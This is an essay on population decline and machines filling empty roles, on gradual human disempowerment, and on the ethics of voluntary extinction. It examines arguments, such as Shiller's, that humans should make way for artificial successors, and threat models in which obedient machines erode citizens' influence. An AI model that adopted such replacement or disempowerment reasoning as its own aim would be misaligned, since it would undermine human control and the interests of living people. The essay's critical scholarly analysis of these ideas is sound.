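| Third | 16 | 84 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 93.6 | 14.6 |

Three generations take about ninety years. By then people fill about one role in sixteen, though no employer ever dismissed anyone.

The example assumes that only one generation works at a time, that every adult works, that nobody migrates, that fertility never recovers and that machines can do every job. Most importantly, it assumes that the number of roles stays at 100. If roles disappeared as fast as people did, 40 people would fill 40 roles and none would be left for machines. Teaching is a little like this, because fewer children need fewer teachers. Care is the opposite, because the second generation's 40 workers have 100 retired people to look after. In other kinds of work, the number of roles stays the same only if demand for the output continues, for example from richer people who buy more or, as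 Kelly expects, from other machines.

The retired people have good reason to welcome the machines, because without them 60 roles' worth of work would go undone, including much of the nursing. It would be unfair to compare this country with one where 100 people still work, because those people do not exist. Filling the vacancies probably makes living people better off at first, but it may not continue to do so.

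### Do harmless steps add up to a harmless whole?

If no single step displaces anyone, the whole process displaces no one. But it might still make people noticeably worse off, even if no single step does, because small losses can add up.

A volunteer fire brigade might have twenty members and need eight to take out its engine. If one member moves away each year, the town can still fight a fire after the twelfth departure but not after the thirteenth. No member does anything wrong by moving, and the thirteenth departure would be harmless if the first twelve had stayed.

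Small losses can also add up without such a threshold. If each new machine makes a government depend slightly less on its citizens, nobody will notice the effect of any one machine, but the citizens may notice the combined effect of ninety.

The vacancy argument would not account for this because it covers only each step's effect on the person who holds the role. An empty role has no holder, so every step passes the test. Repeating the test 93 times gives no information about people who hold other roles or have retired.

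A loss that builds up this way may not be any employer's fault, but a government is in a different position because it can see the total and change the rules. A town council, for example, ought to notice that its fire brigade is down to nine members.

### How people lose influence when institutions stop needing them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how such a loss could happen. They worry that people will slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover by machines. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), one researcher calls this "a civilization-scale problem".

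Their argument starts with why large institutions serve people at all. People have some open control over institutions, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, and a firm needs staff and customers. Because people can refuse to fill these roles, even a selfish ruler or manager has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

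That reason weakens as machines take over these functions. A general strike would stop all work in the first generation of the example but only about a sixteenth of it in the fourth, and machines could soon take over that share too. If every role yielded the same tax, the government would collect 94 per cent of its revenue from machines or their owners by the fourth generation.

Open forms of control can weaken too, because a government that no longer needs its citizens has less to lose by ignoring them. Losses in one area may then spread to others. People who dislike how the economy affects them usually turn to the state for help, which works only if the state still responds to them. The firms that own the machines can also spend their profits on politics and the media. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. They also distinguish a fall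 in people's share of influence, which is compatible with living well, from a loss so complete that people cannot meet their basic needs.

None of this depends on how the roles became empty. Imagine two countries, each with 40 people and 60 machines at work. In one, employers dismissed 60 people. In the other, the 60 people who would have held those jobs were never born. Both governments get the same share of their taxes from machines and have equally little to fear from a strike. The second country has avoided a great deal of misery, but it also lacks 60 unemployed people who would vote, protest and warn everyone else.

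If a machine can do any job for the equivalent of $25 an hour, the 40 workers in the second country cannot bargain for much more than that, however scarce they are. In the American data up to 2020, wages did grow faster where birth rates had been low, but machines could not do most jobs in those years. If machines remain unable to do some essential jobs, the few people who can do them could demand much higher pay.

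People may also have less influence than the number of roles they hold suggests. An official who signs whatever the software drafts would still count as one of the 40. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams do better than unaided people but their work reflects human values less well, important decisions could drift away from what people want even while people hold the posts.

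### Oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government does not need its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI models by the amount of text they process, argues that such governments have little reason to look after their people. It predicts the same for governments that tax AI instead of workers, and so recommends that they pass the new tax before they lose interest in their citizens. However, it says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about the two Gulf states.

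In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue the opposite, using Qatar, another Gulf state, as their example. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of Qatar's workforce, and its citizens can retire at 50 on minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month. Barnett and colleagues expect machines to support all of humanity in much the same way.

Qatar counts against the simplest version of the argument from need. Its migrants do nearly all the work but are ineligible for most of the benefits, while its citizens live well in an economy that hardly needs their work. Legal status seems to matter more there than usefulness. But Qatar's emir holds most of the political power, so its citizens would have little recourse if a future emir became less generous.

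### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the researcher Tom Davidson agrees that human wages will disappear but points out that some people will still own the land, companies and machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to these owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies may push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments can tax anything above that. According to Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Robin Hanson similarly pictures people living well on what they own while vast numbers of machines earn only enough to subsist.

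Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which doesn't reliably do what people want. This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it makes little difference to a retired bus driver whether everyone has lost influence or everyone except a few thousand people has. Davidson also accepts that governments may stop putting ordinary citizens first once they no longer need their labour.

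He also doubts that handing decisions to machines is bad in itself, since well-aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than we are. He thinks a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond. The vacancy case would be slower than most, giving people ninety years to notice what is happening. But early on, the people most able to respond would still be living comfortably from the arrangement, and later generations would have less power to change it.

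Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual decline depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes things worse, but leave out the movements, conflicts and changes of attitude that might slow or reverse the process. People have often resisted or redirected new technologies, so his criticism is fair for a future of mass dismissals, but weaker for one in which machines fill only empty roles. This is consistent with Larry Fink's forecast of less social friction in shrinking countries.

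### Could everyone live like a pensioner?

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can get by without being needed at work. They keep their votes, savings and legal rights for decades after they stop working. Hanson has compared the future of humanity to the retirement of a whole species. In *Retiring Humans*, on Overcoming Bias, he says many people think only empathy stops the rest of us from killing retirees and taking their property, and that people who think this overlook the economic reasons for respecting property rights.

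Barnett and colleagues add that rich countries have steadily spent more on people who don't work. Public social spending has risen from single-digit percentages of national income in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 per cent now. They calculate that if automation raised American output tenfold and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult an average of more than $150,000 a year. A shrinking population would make this easier, since fewer people would share the money. All three work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human labour as soon as possible, so they have a stake in an optimistic forecast, but the rise in social spending is real.

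Pensioners have some protection that people would lack if everyone were retired. Most have younger relatives or friends who work, and workers vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, the money would have to come from someone or something else, which would need its own reason to keep paying.

Guive Assadi, also of Mechanize, suggests such a reason in episode 48 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI research. He imagines people living entirely off what they own, among machines that also own property. The property in Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, and the other 49 American states could change the constitution and share it out. He thinks they don't because everyone else would then wonder who was next and have less reason to work or invest, and that machines that owned property would refrain from robbing people for the same reason.

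The host, Daniel Filan, objected that machines could single out those who produce nothing and exclude only them. Assadi replied that most machines would expect newer models to make them obsolete one day, and so would not want a rule that lets others rob the useless. This holds only if progress continues and owners can't simply upgrade their old machines. Assadi said he did not want to rely too much on the comparison with retired people, since humans have special norms about the old.

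For the arrangement to last, people would need to own a share of the machines, or have a firm legal claim to part of the machines' output, before wages stopped mattering, because afterwards they would have little to bargain with. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys ways for governments to share out income during such a change. Courts and police would also have to enforce these claims for people who could not strike or emigrate to better-paid work. Enforcement matters more for pensioners than for workers, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn money.

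People who relied on a basic income from the government would be especially vulnerable. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours that people with no other income could get ahead only by campaigning for larger payments. He fears that supporting them would come to look irresponsible, since the same resources might run millions of virtual beings who seemed more deserving.

People would also have to be able to change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that when we delegate decisions, we usually keep ways to alter the goals and rules we have set. It considers disempowerment permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back. Formal authority may not be enough. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend them. A future parliament might likewise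 keep its building and its elections after its members could no longer understand or overrule the systems that ran the country.

### When it matters that a person does the job

Even a rich and secure population could lose something if machines did some jobs worse than people, or differently. A bus passenger mainly wants to reach the right stop safely, and a machine driver can provide that. But the value of a carer, teacher or companion may depend on who fills the role. A machine might teach fractions well, but children also learn from watching how an adult handles a quarrel or admits a mistake.

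The evidence on comfort and companionship is surprisingly favourable to machines. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to imagine painful events, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each event, participants chose whether to receive a sympathetic message from a person or an AI. Across four studies, they chose people significantly more often, but rated the AI's messages higher and said these made them feel more heard. In one study, some of the human messages came from trained crisis responders, and another study used events from the participants' own lives.

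People's beliefs about who wrote a message also matter. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which AI replies lost their advantage when people believed that an AI had written them. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and by humans. So a lonely person may get a good deal of comfort from a machine, but some of what they value is the thought that another person took the trouble, which a machine can provide only by deceiving them.

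A short message is also very different from months of company. In a randomised trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to the chatbot Replika every day for 21 days while others played word games. Among the 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). However, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being.

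Results for older people are more encouraging. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults who lived alone, half of whom had a care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in that half relative to the other. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company were less lonely, and the difference was more than twice as large among people with few human ties as among those with many. But among users, those who depended on it more were lonelier. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether dependence caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

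Most of these longer studies compare a machine companion with a game or with no companion, rather than with a human carer. That is the right comparison for a care home that has tried and failed to find anyone. It supports the vacancy argument, because machines seem to help most where few people are around. But it doesn't show whether a country should accept the loss of human care.

*Investigating Elderly Individuals’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Powered Companion Robots* reports that older people accept robots for reminders, housework and conversation, but are reluctant to let them help with bathing or using the toilet. Some might prefer a machine for such private tasks, but residents of a home with no human staff could not choose a person instead. Participants in London and Osaka who considered a talking robot liked the idea of company, but one of their worries was that it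 would replace human contact.

Kelly would leave companionship and sitting with the sick to people, but population decline makes these the hardest roles to fill with people. In the example, the third generation has 16 people for every 100 in their grandparents' generation. Even if none of the grandchildren had a job, each would have about six elderly people to visit. Some old people would have friends their own age, but many would spend their last years mostly with machines, and a last generation would have nobody younger.

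Officials also matter to people because someone has to answer for official decisions. If a clerk wrongly stops a woman's pension, she can demand an explanation, appeal, and complain to a politician who wants her vote. Software might give a better explanation than the clerk could, but it has no job to lose and no conscience. A government can partly address this by making a named person responsible for each system, with the power to reverse its decisions. That person also needs time to review cases, since nobody can meaningfully answer for a million decisions a day.

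Human officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. A police officer may decline to fire on a crowd, and a tax inspector may leak an order to harass the government's critics. A ruler who wants such orders carried out needs many people to cooperate. If machines that always obey replace officers as they retire, the force may become cheaper and more polite without any officer losing a job. But people in the crowd will have lost the protection of officers who might refuse to fire, even if they never knew they had it.

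## Is it wrong for humanity to die out if nobody is killed or forced?

The losses in the hundred-roles example fall on people who are alive. If birth rates never recover, there will eventually be nobody left to lose anything. Leaving machines out makes it easier to judge whether voluntary extinction would be wrong, so we will assume for now that nothing replaces humanity.

If every country had South Korea's recent rate of 0.9 children per woman, humanity would take about 27 generations, or some 800 years, to shrink from today's 8 billion people to none.

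### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. People might object to either one. Torres compares them to dying and being dead. Someone may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, while someone else may dread both.

Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. Torres sorts philosophers into three groups by what else they believe. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. On further-loss views, the world afterwards is also bad because it lacks something valuable, such as happy lives or scientific discovery. On pro-extinctionist views, the world afterwards is better than a world with people in it, even if getting there would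 be terrible.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. On an equivalence view, killing the last 1 per cent adds only their deaths and suffering. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was by far the larger one, because it also prevents everything the survivors' descendants would have done. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, though in that case others will outlive them.

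Nobody dies early in a voluntary extinction, so the three views give very different answers. On an equivalence view, nothing bad need happen. Narveson, who first described the procreation asymmetry, concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with some people staying celibate, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children.

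David Benatar, the best-known pro-extinctionist, would welcome humanity dying out without killing or force. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. So an empty world's lack of pain is good, and its lack of pleasure is not bad. Benatar accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children, and *Confessions of an Antinatalist Philosopher* also supports only voluntary extinction. But anyone who agrees with Parfit that our reasons to prevent misery and to create happiness differ only in degree will reject Benatar's argument, since enough happiness could then make a populated world better than an empty one.

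### Four reasons against extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) asks which objections to extinction a contractualist such as Scanlon can make. Scanlon lets people reject a moral principle only for reasons that belong to some individual and don't appeal to impersonal value, which is value that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. For example, a farmer can reject a principle because it lets a factory poison her well, but not merely because following it would make the universe less beautiful.

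Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. One is that it would prevent millions of people from being born. She excludes this because someone who is never created bears no burden, and so has no standpoint from which to object. Another is the loss of rational life and civilisation. A living violinist could object if the last orchestra closed, but once the last person has died, nobody is left to be deprived of music. The other two are that existing people would suffer pain or early death, and that they would be psychologically traumatised. A contractualist can accept both as reasons because they concern harm to particular people.

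Releasing a virus that kills everyone would be very wrong, for the same reasons that make any mass killing wrong. A gradual and voluntary end is different because choosing not to have children doesn't cut anyone's life short. But the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to produce its food or nurse it.

Woolfe (2025), in *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Continue the Human Race?*, notes that antinatalists, who think it is wrong to have children, admit that the last generation would face hardship. Benatar calls having children to avoid this "a giant procreative Ponzi scheme", because each generation saves itself by creating another with the same problem. The comparison is a little unfair. A Ponzi scheme collapses because it needs more and more investors, but a population only has to replace itself, and could keep caring for its old people for as long as the Earth can support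 it. Still, someone has to be last eventually. Their hardship is a good reason to prepare for the end, and a gradual decline would leave far fewer people in that position than if everyone stopped having children tomorrow.

The psychological harms are harder to dismiss. Suppose a woman in a shrinking village has three children, and then the school closes because most of her neighbours had none. Her neighbours chose freely, but she never agreed to the result. Watching the village empty may distress her, and a contractualist has to count that distress.

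However, contractualists also have to consider the burdens the alternative principle would place on other people. To keep the village going, some neighbours would have to go through pregnancy and spend twenty years raising children they did not want. That is a much heavier burden than hers, so she can't reasonably reject a principle that lets them stay childless. She has a stronger case against a principle that lets the government abandon the people who remain. Finneron-Burns concludes that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive at the time.

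That condition would be hard to meet near the end, even if people had freely chosen to have few children for twenty generations. Once only a few thousand people were left, scattered over several continents, a young man who badly wanted a family might never meet anyone he could have one with, and so remain childless against his will.

### Might people who are never born have a claim?

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the exclusion of possible people. They consider an argument that non-existence is equal in value to a life neither good nor bad, so anyone who misses out on a good life is worse off. But almost everything we do affects who is born later. If everyone who never exists as a result could object, their objections would rule out almost every principle.

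Beard and Kaczmarek therefore start from Parfit's view that a happy life can be good for someone without being *better* for them than never existing. If we choose not to create a person whose life would be good for them, nobody is worse off, but we have failed to provide a benefit. Finneron-Burns asks only about burdens, and Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we also have an interest in receiving benefits. We could therefore have a reason to create someone who would be glad to be alive, just as we could have a reason not to create someone who would be miserable.

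This argument keeps the No Complainants Claim's idea that a wrong needs a victim, but Parfit's wording of the claim covers only people who exist or will exist. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore have to widen "someone" to include people who would have existed if we had acted differently. This is a large change, because it gives up the simplest explanation of the procreation asymmetry. They accept that nothing they say forces a contractualist to make this change, and they call the view that potential people have no claims "a legitimate position".

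Even with the change, voluntary extinction may not be wrong. To avoid a duty to create everyone we can, Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that existing people's claims could take priority over those of possible people. A couple who do not want a child would then probably have the stronger claim. Pointing to trillions of possible people doesn't obviously help, because under Scanlon's limits they can't combine their individual complaints. The argument against extinction has more force when the burden on existing people is small, for example if a government could cheaply help willing parents and doesn't.

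### Do we owe it to past generations to continue?

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that letting humanity die out could wrong people who are already dead. Many people in the past sacrificed far more than duty required for the sake of later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard argue that preventing extinction makes those sacrifices more worthwhile, and that we wrong past people if we squander what they gave up. They don't claim that this makes the dead worse off. Finneron-Burns has disputed both the claim about worthwhile sacrifices and the account of how we wrong past people.

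This objection accepts the basic idea behind the No Complainants Claim. Parfit's wording leaves out the dead, but Finneron-Burns's version includes anyone who *did* exist. Many of us think we can wrong the dead. If you promise a dying friend to look after her dog and then leave it at a shelter the next day, you seem to have wronged her, even though she will never know.

But we made no promise to most past generations. Suppose villagers in 1700 spent their lives draining a marsh so that their descendants could farm it. If the descendants do so for 400 years and then gradually die out, the villagers' work has fed about sixteen generations. Feeding thirty might have made the work even more worthwhile, but it is hard to call it wasted. Giving people something they never asked for also doesn't usually put them under an obligation. An uncle who leaves his niece a piano may hope that her family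 will always play it, but his gift doesn't oblige her grandchildren to learn.

Our ancestors also wanted different things. Some went to prison so that women could decide for themselves whether to have children, and a duty to have children for the sake of the past would fit badly with their sacrifice. The objection is stronger against people who deliberately end a shared project they could easily have continued than against a population that shrinks because millions of people, for their own reasons, have one child or none.

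### What living people lose if nobody comes after them

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, looks instead at people who are alive. He uses "afterlife" to mean that other people will go on living after we die. He asks us to imagine that we will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. He thinks few of us would shrug this off because we would not be there to see it.

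Much of what we do would also seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher can happily work towards a cure that may take many decades and mostly benefit people not yet born, even though she knows she will die before it is found. But there would be little point if everyone else were going to die soon after her. Scheffler thinks much the same is true of efforts to reform institutions, build bridges or carry on a tradition.

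The asteroid kills people we love, which may be most of what horrifies us. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but the world is full of apathy and despair, and people lose interest even in food, music and sex. Scheffler conjectures only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities.

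Scheffler contrasts this with how we react to knowing that everyone now alive will die. World leaders don't hold crisis meetings about it, and people still write novels and plant trees. He concludes that, in one specific sense, it matters more to us that strangers will be born than that we and the people we love will survive.

Scheffler doubts that this is only because people in the novel expected humanity to continue and then found out that it wouldn't. He thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack that confidence from the start. Nobody can test this, and people adapt to many things that would have horrified their grandparents.

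Scheffler's objection is consistent with the No Complainants Claim, since the people who lose something are alive and can complain. It also fits into Finneron-Burns's theory as a form of psychological trauma, so a contractualist can take it as seriously as any other harm to living people. How large the harm would be in a decline that takes 800 years remains unclear.

Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book based on the lectures, suggests that perhaps only an imminent end would demoralise us. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, a nine-year-old stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh because that is billions of years away, but his reaction would be reasonable if it were six months away. The reviewer adds that someone who cares about the future only for the sake of their own projects might be satisfied if humanity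 lasted a few more generations. If so, people at the start of a long decline would lose little, and most of the loss would fall on the last two or three generations. Handfield similarly argues that the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its final few generations.

Smaller communities would reach that point much earlier. At 0.9 children per woman and without migration, South Korea's population would fall from 52 million to about 11,000 in ten generations. Scheffler stresses how much people care about the survival of their own nation, language or faith, partly because it lets them feel at home in a future they will not see. Centuries before humanity died out, a Korean poet might therefore have good reason to feel that she was running out of readers.

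Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, accepts that people might react as Scheffler predicts but questions whether they should. If an artist carving an ice sculpture for one evening's guests learned halfway through that humanity had become infertile, the guests would still enjoy the sculpture just as much. Timmerman thinks most people mainly do work like this, which benefits people who are already alive. The cancer researcher does lose something, but she could move to other work that means as much to her, such as caring for today's patients.

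Timmerman grants that people who had planned their lives around having children, or had trained as teachers or paediatricians, would still have reason to be upset, even if their lives turned out just as well. In a voluntary decline, people could still have children and would have generations of warning before the teaching jobs disappeared, so they would lose less than the people in James's novel, who lost the chance of children all at once.

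Scheffler's argument does suggest that people without children may depend as much as parents do on other people having them. Each couple can reasonably think that their decision makes no difference to whether humanity continues, but all of them would be worse off if every couple decided not to have children. Like the volunteers who leave the fire brigade one by one, they may do nothing wrong individually and still have reason to want a government to act.

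### Humanity as something valuable in itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Johann Frick (2017) argues that we should help humanity last because it has final value, which means that it is valuable for its own sake. He has in mind our capacity for language and rational thought, our response to moral reasons, our art and science, and our sense of history. Frick, whose defence of the procreation asymmetry we discussed earlier, does not think we should prevent extinction in order to create more happy people.

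This view explains why we might regret the end of humanity without wanting as many people as possible. If only the number of happy lives mattered, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived all at once and then died out or lived over a million years. Frick thinks we have a reason to want humanity to last longer that doesn't also favor a larger population at any one time, so a stable population of half a billion could satisfy him.

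In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns tests Frick's claim that we can cherish something without wanting more instances of it. That is true of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can protect without building another. But people die, so respecting the people who exist now would be compatible with letting humanity end. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, for which we have to plant new trees but not more forests. We would then have to specify how many trees make a forest.

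Her examples also show that Frick needs to say exactly what is valuable. If a virus left everyone healthy but unable to reason, our species would continue without much of what he admires. If only one man and one woman survived a catastrophe and struggled to feed themselves, humanity would not be extinct, but few people would feel reassured. A shrinking population could lose much of what Frick values long before the last person died, because a few hundred people can't sustain a university or an orchestra. But if the abilities matter rather than the species, something other than people might be able to carry them on.

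Frick rejects the No Complainants Claim. He argues that letting humanity end would be a failure to value it properly, even if no individual had a complaint. Humanity has no experiences or interests apart from those of its members, so treating humanity itself as the victim would not save the claim. Scanlon can accept Frick's reason as belonging to the part of morality outside what we owe to one another.

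Frick's reason for preserving humanity may not oblige any particular person to have children. A medieval cathedral may be valuable for its own sake, and a town may have a duty to maintain it if it can afford the repairs, but no resident has to give up her career to become a stonemason. Having a child requires far more of a person than most acts of conservation do, so humanity's value seems to be a better reason for public spending on families than for concluding that a childless couple has done wrong.

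### Worse, though it wrongs nobody

On total views, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being overall. Every life worth living therefore adds just as much good however many other people there are. A stable population of one billion people who each live to eighty would produce 12.5 trillion lives in a million years, more than 1,500 times the number of people alive now. If those lives would be good on balance, even a painless extinction would be an enormous loss.

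On total views, the No Complainants Claim is false, because an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. Timmerman gives an example that makes this easier to believe. In it, astronomers have overwhelming evidence that intelligent beings will soon appear on a distant planet and live good lives there for hundreds of millions of years. The astronomers then learn that a black hole will destroy the planet just before life begins. No one has died, and no one on Earth is worse off, but it would be odd to feel nothing. Timmerman thinks some regret is fitting simply because the world will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. He would say the same about the end of humanity, even if it were bad for no one.

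Frick challenges total views with an observation by the philosopher John Broome. When governments decide whether to make a road safer, they count the people it would save but ignore those people's descendants, whose lives would contain far more well-being in total. This suggests that we think adding people to the world is neutral. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we may ignore the descendants because we know so little about them. When we do know something, such as that genetic screening could spare future people a disability, we count that effect.

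Beard and Kaczmarek also point out an awkward result of treating happy lives as neutral but miserable ones as bad. Any large generation will include a few people whose lives are not worth living. If only their lives count, each new generation makes the world worse, however happy everyone else is. Someone who denies that happy lives add value may therefore find it hard to avoid Benatar's conclusion that humanity should die out.

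But total views imply what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourishes. This is a reason to be cautious about total views, but it doesn't prove them false, because all known theories in this area have some consequence that is hard to accept. Someone can also think the loss of future happiness matters without thinking that it outweighs everything else.

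Even if voluntary extinction would be very bad, it doesn't follow that anyone acts wrongly in bringing it about. Parfit's own principle rules out making things go much worse only when we had a blameless alternative that was worse for nobody. Having a child is not such an alternative for a couple who don't want one, because it would be worse for them. Forcing them to have one would violate their rights.

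A government is in a different position if many of its citizens want children they can't afford. Helping them still costs taxpayers something, so it does not quite meet Parfit's condition either, but in a rich country the cost could be small compared with what is at stake. The help would not need to end the decline to be worthwhile. If the whole world had Sweden's rate of 1.43 children per woman, humanity would last about another 1,800 years. An extra 0.2 children per woman, roughly the gap in UNFPA's survey, would raise that to about 2,700 years, and any generation in those extra 900 years could decide to have more children.

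## Is succession peaceful if machines take over only as humans dwindle?

Some philosophers and AI researchers think machines that outlived humanity could live so much better than we do that we should make way for them. Shiller argued for this in 2017 and wanted it to happen without violence.

### Shiller's case for making way

One of Shiller's two assumptions is that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, so that they could fall in love, doubt themselves or enjoy a mathematical proof. He admits that consciousness is the controversial part, and he only briefly defends the claim that such minds could have it. He argues that if neurons control what we do, and engineers can copy what neurons do, the right arrangement of artificial neurons would act just as we do. He thinks it would then be hard to deny that such a system has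 experiences too.

Shiller also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave our faults out of artificial creatures. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made anyone happy, so we grow old, want things we cannot have and treat one another cruelly. Shiller expects that artificial creatures could be wise, loyal, good-humoured and eternally healthy.

He then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should make small sacrifices when these would make later generations' lives much better, whoever those generations turn out to be. He starts from a more widely accepted counterpart, that we should not improve our own lives when doing so would harm future generations far more than it helps us. Anyone who objects to heating the planet for cheap energy already believes something like this.

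Shiller argues that the ban on harming the future also gives us a reason to improve it. Failing to help is usually less bad than hurting, but he thinks the non-identity problem undermines this distinction. If our choices determine who will exist, a ban on lowering well-being can only mean a ban on choosing a worse-off generation over a better-off one, which gives us a reason to choose the better-off one. He adds that most policies with long-lasting effects do some harm and some good, and if only the harm counted, we could hardly adopt any of them.

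In the last step, Shiller argues that the effort, land, energy and raw materials that support human lives are limited, and that artificial creatures could make better use of them. His Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once we can design creatures who have significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and use the resources to support them. He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animals, which would end the suffering of animals in the wild.

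Shiller's argument does not justify forcing people who oppose it to accept humanity's replacement by artificial successors, and nobody has to commit suicide. People could still choose to have biological children. Humanity could end when one generation raises artificial children instead, or it could dwindle over several generations. He sees no reason why the last people must despair, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. Those offspring could also nurse them, which would remove one of the hardships that a contractualist has to count. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

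He considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures the right amount of it, including a natural death or bad luck in love. The second is that medicine could cure our faults. He replies that our bodies would still need a great deal of farmland and space. The third is that the world is better with variety in it. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than people do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

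Shiller says readers who find the conclusion unacceptable may treat the argument as a *reductio* and reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that anyone can create artificial minds or know that they have done so. They could identify something valuable in humans that nothing else can replace. Or they could hold that we owe little to future generations, a view he calls extreme.

A defender of the vacancy argument may have to take that last option. If an act is wrong only when it wrongs someone, then a generation that ruins the climate does nothing wrong to people who would not otherwise have existed, and Shiller's argument loses its starting premise. So it is hard to argue both that machines may take our place because this wrongs nobody and that we ought to make way for them for the sake of future generations.

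### Competing for the same land

Kelly expects machines to make up for children nobody was going to have, "in service of our own definition of progress and human success", as he writes on The Technium. Shiller wants people to have artificial children instead of biological ones. Suppose a valley has room for either 200 family houses or a data centre where artificial creatures live. If no families are coming, as in Kelly's version, the data centre takes nothing from anyone. Families might well have come in Shiller's version, but the creatures get the valley because they would make better use of it.

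*Eigenism* (2026) describes a cruder argument of this kind, based on the number of lives rather than their quality. If the resources that support one fragile human life could support many contented digital minds, the argument goes, utilitarianism implies that we should replace ourselves. In its example, a hundred trillion barely happy AIs have more total happiness than human civilisation. *Eigenism* rejects this version of the Repugnant Conclusion, partly because creating so many AIs would damage the social fabric. That objection is weaker against Shiller, who wants very good lives, not a vast number of poor ones. But in both arguments humans and machines compete for the means to live, which is more serious than competing for jobs.

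Kelly's machines might end up in the same contest, although he does not intend it. He expects robots to use most of what factories produce, so they will need metal, land and electricity. A robot that fills an empty post at a care home takes no one's job, but it uses power that other people may want. If machines made homes and electricity more expensive, some couples like Ana and Tom would put off a second child, and more posts would be empty in twenty years. If machines made everything else much cheaper, those couples might be better off. The vacancy argument doesn't settle which will happen, because it concerns only who holds the role.

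### A vacancy made on purpose

Suppose a bus driver retires early because she thinks a machine would drive her route better and wants to make room for it. Her post is vacant, and she has no complaint because she gave it up freely. But the company cannot justify the machine by saying that nobody was left to drive the bus. It has to argue that the machine is better, which people can dispute.

Shiller recommends the population decline that would leave roles for machines to fill, rather than taking it as given. He therefore can't also cite the decline as a reason for the machines, and his case depends entirely on how good the artificial lives would be.

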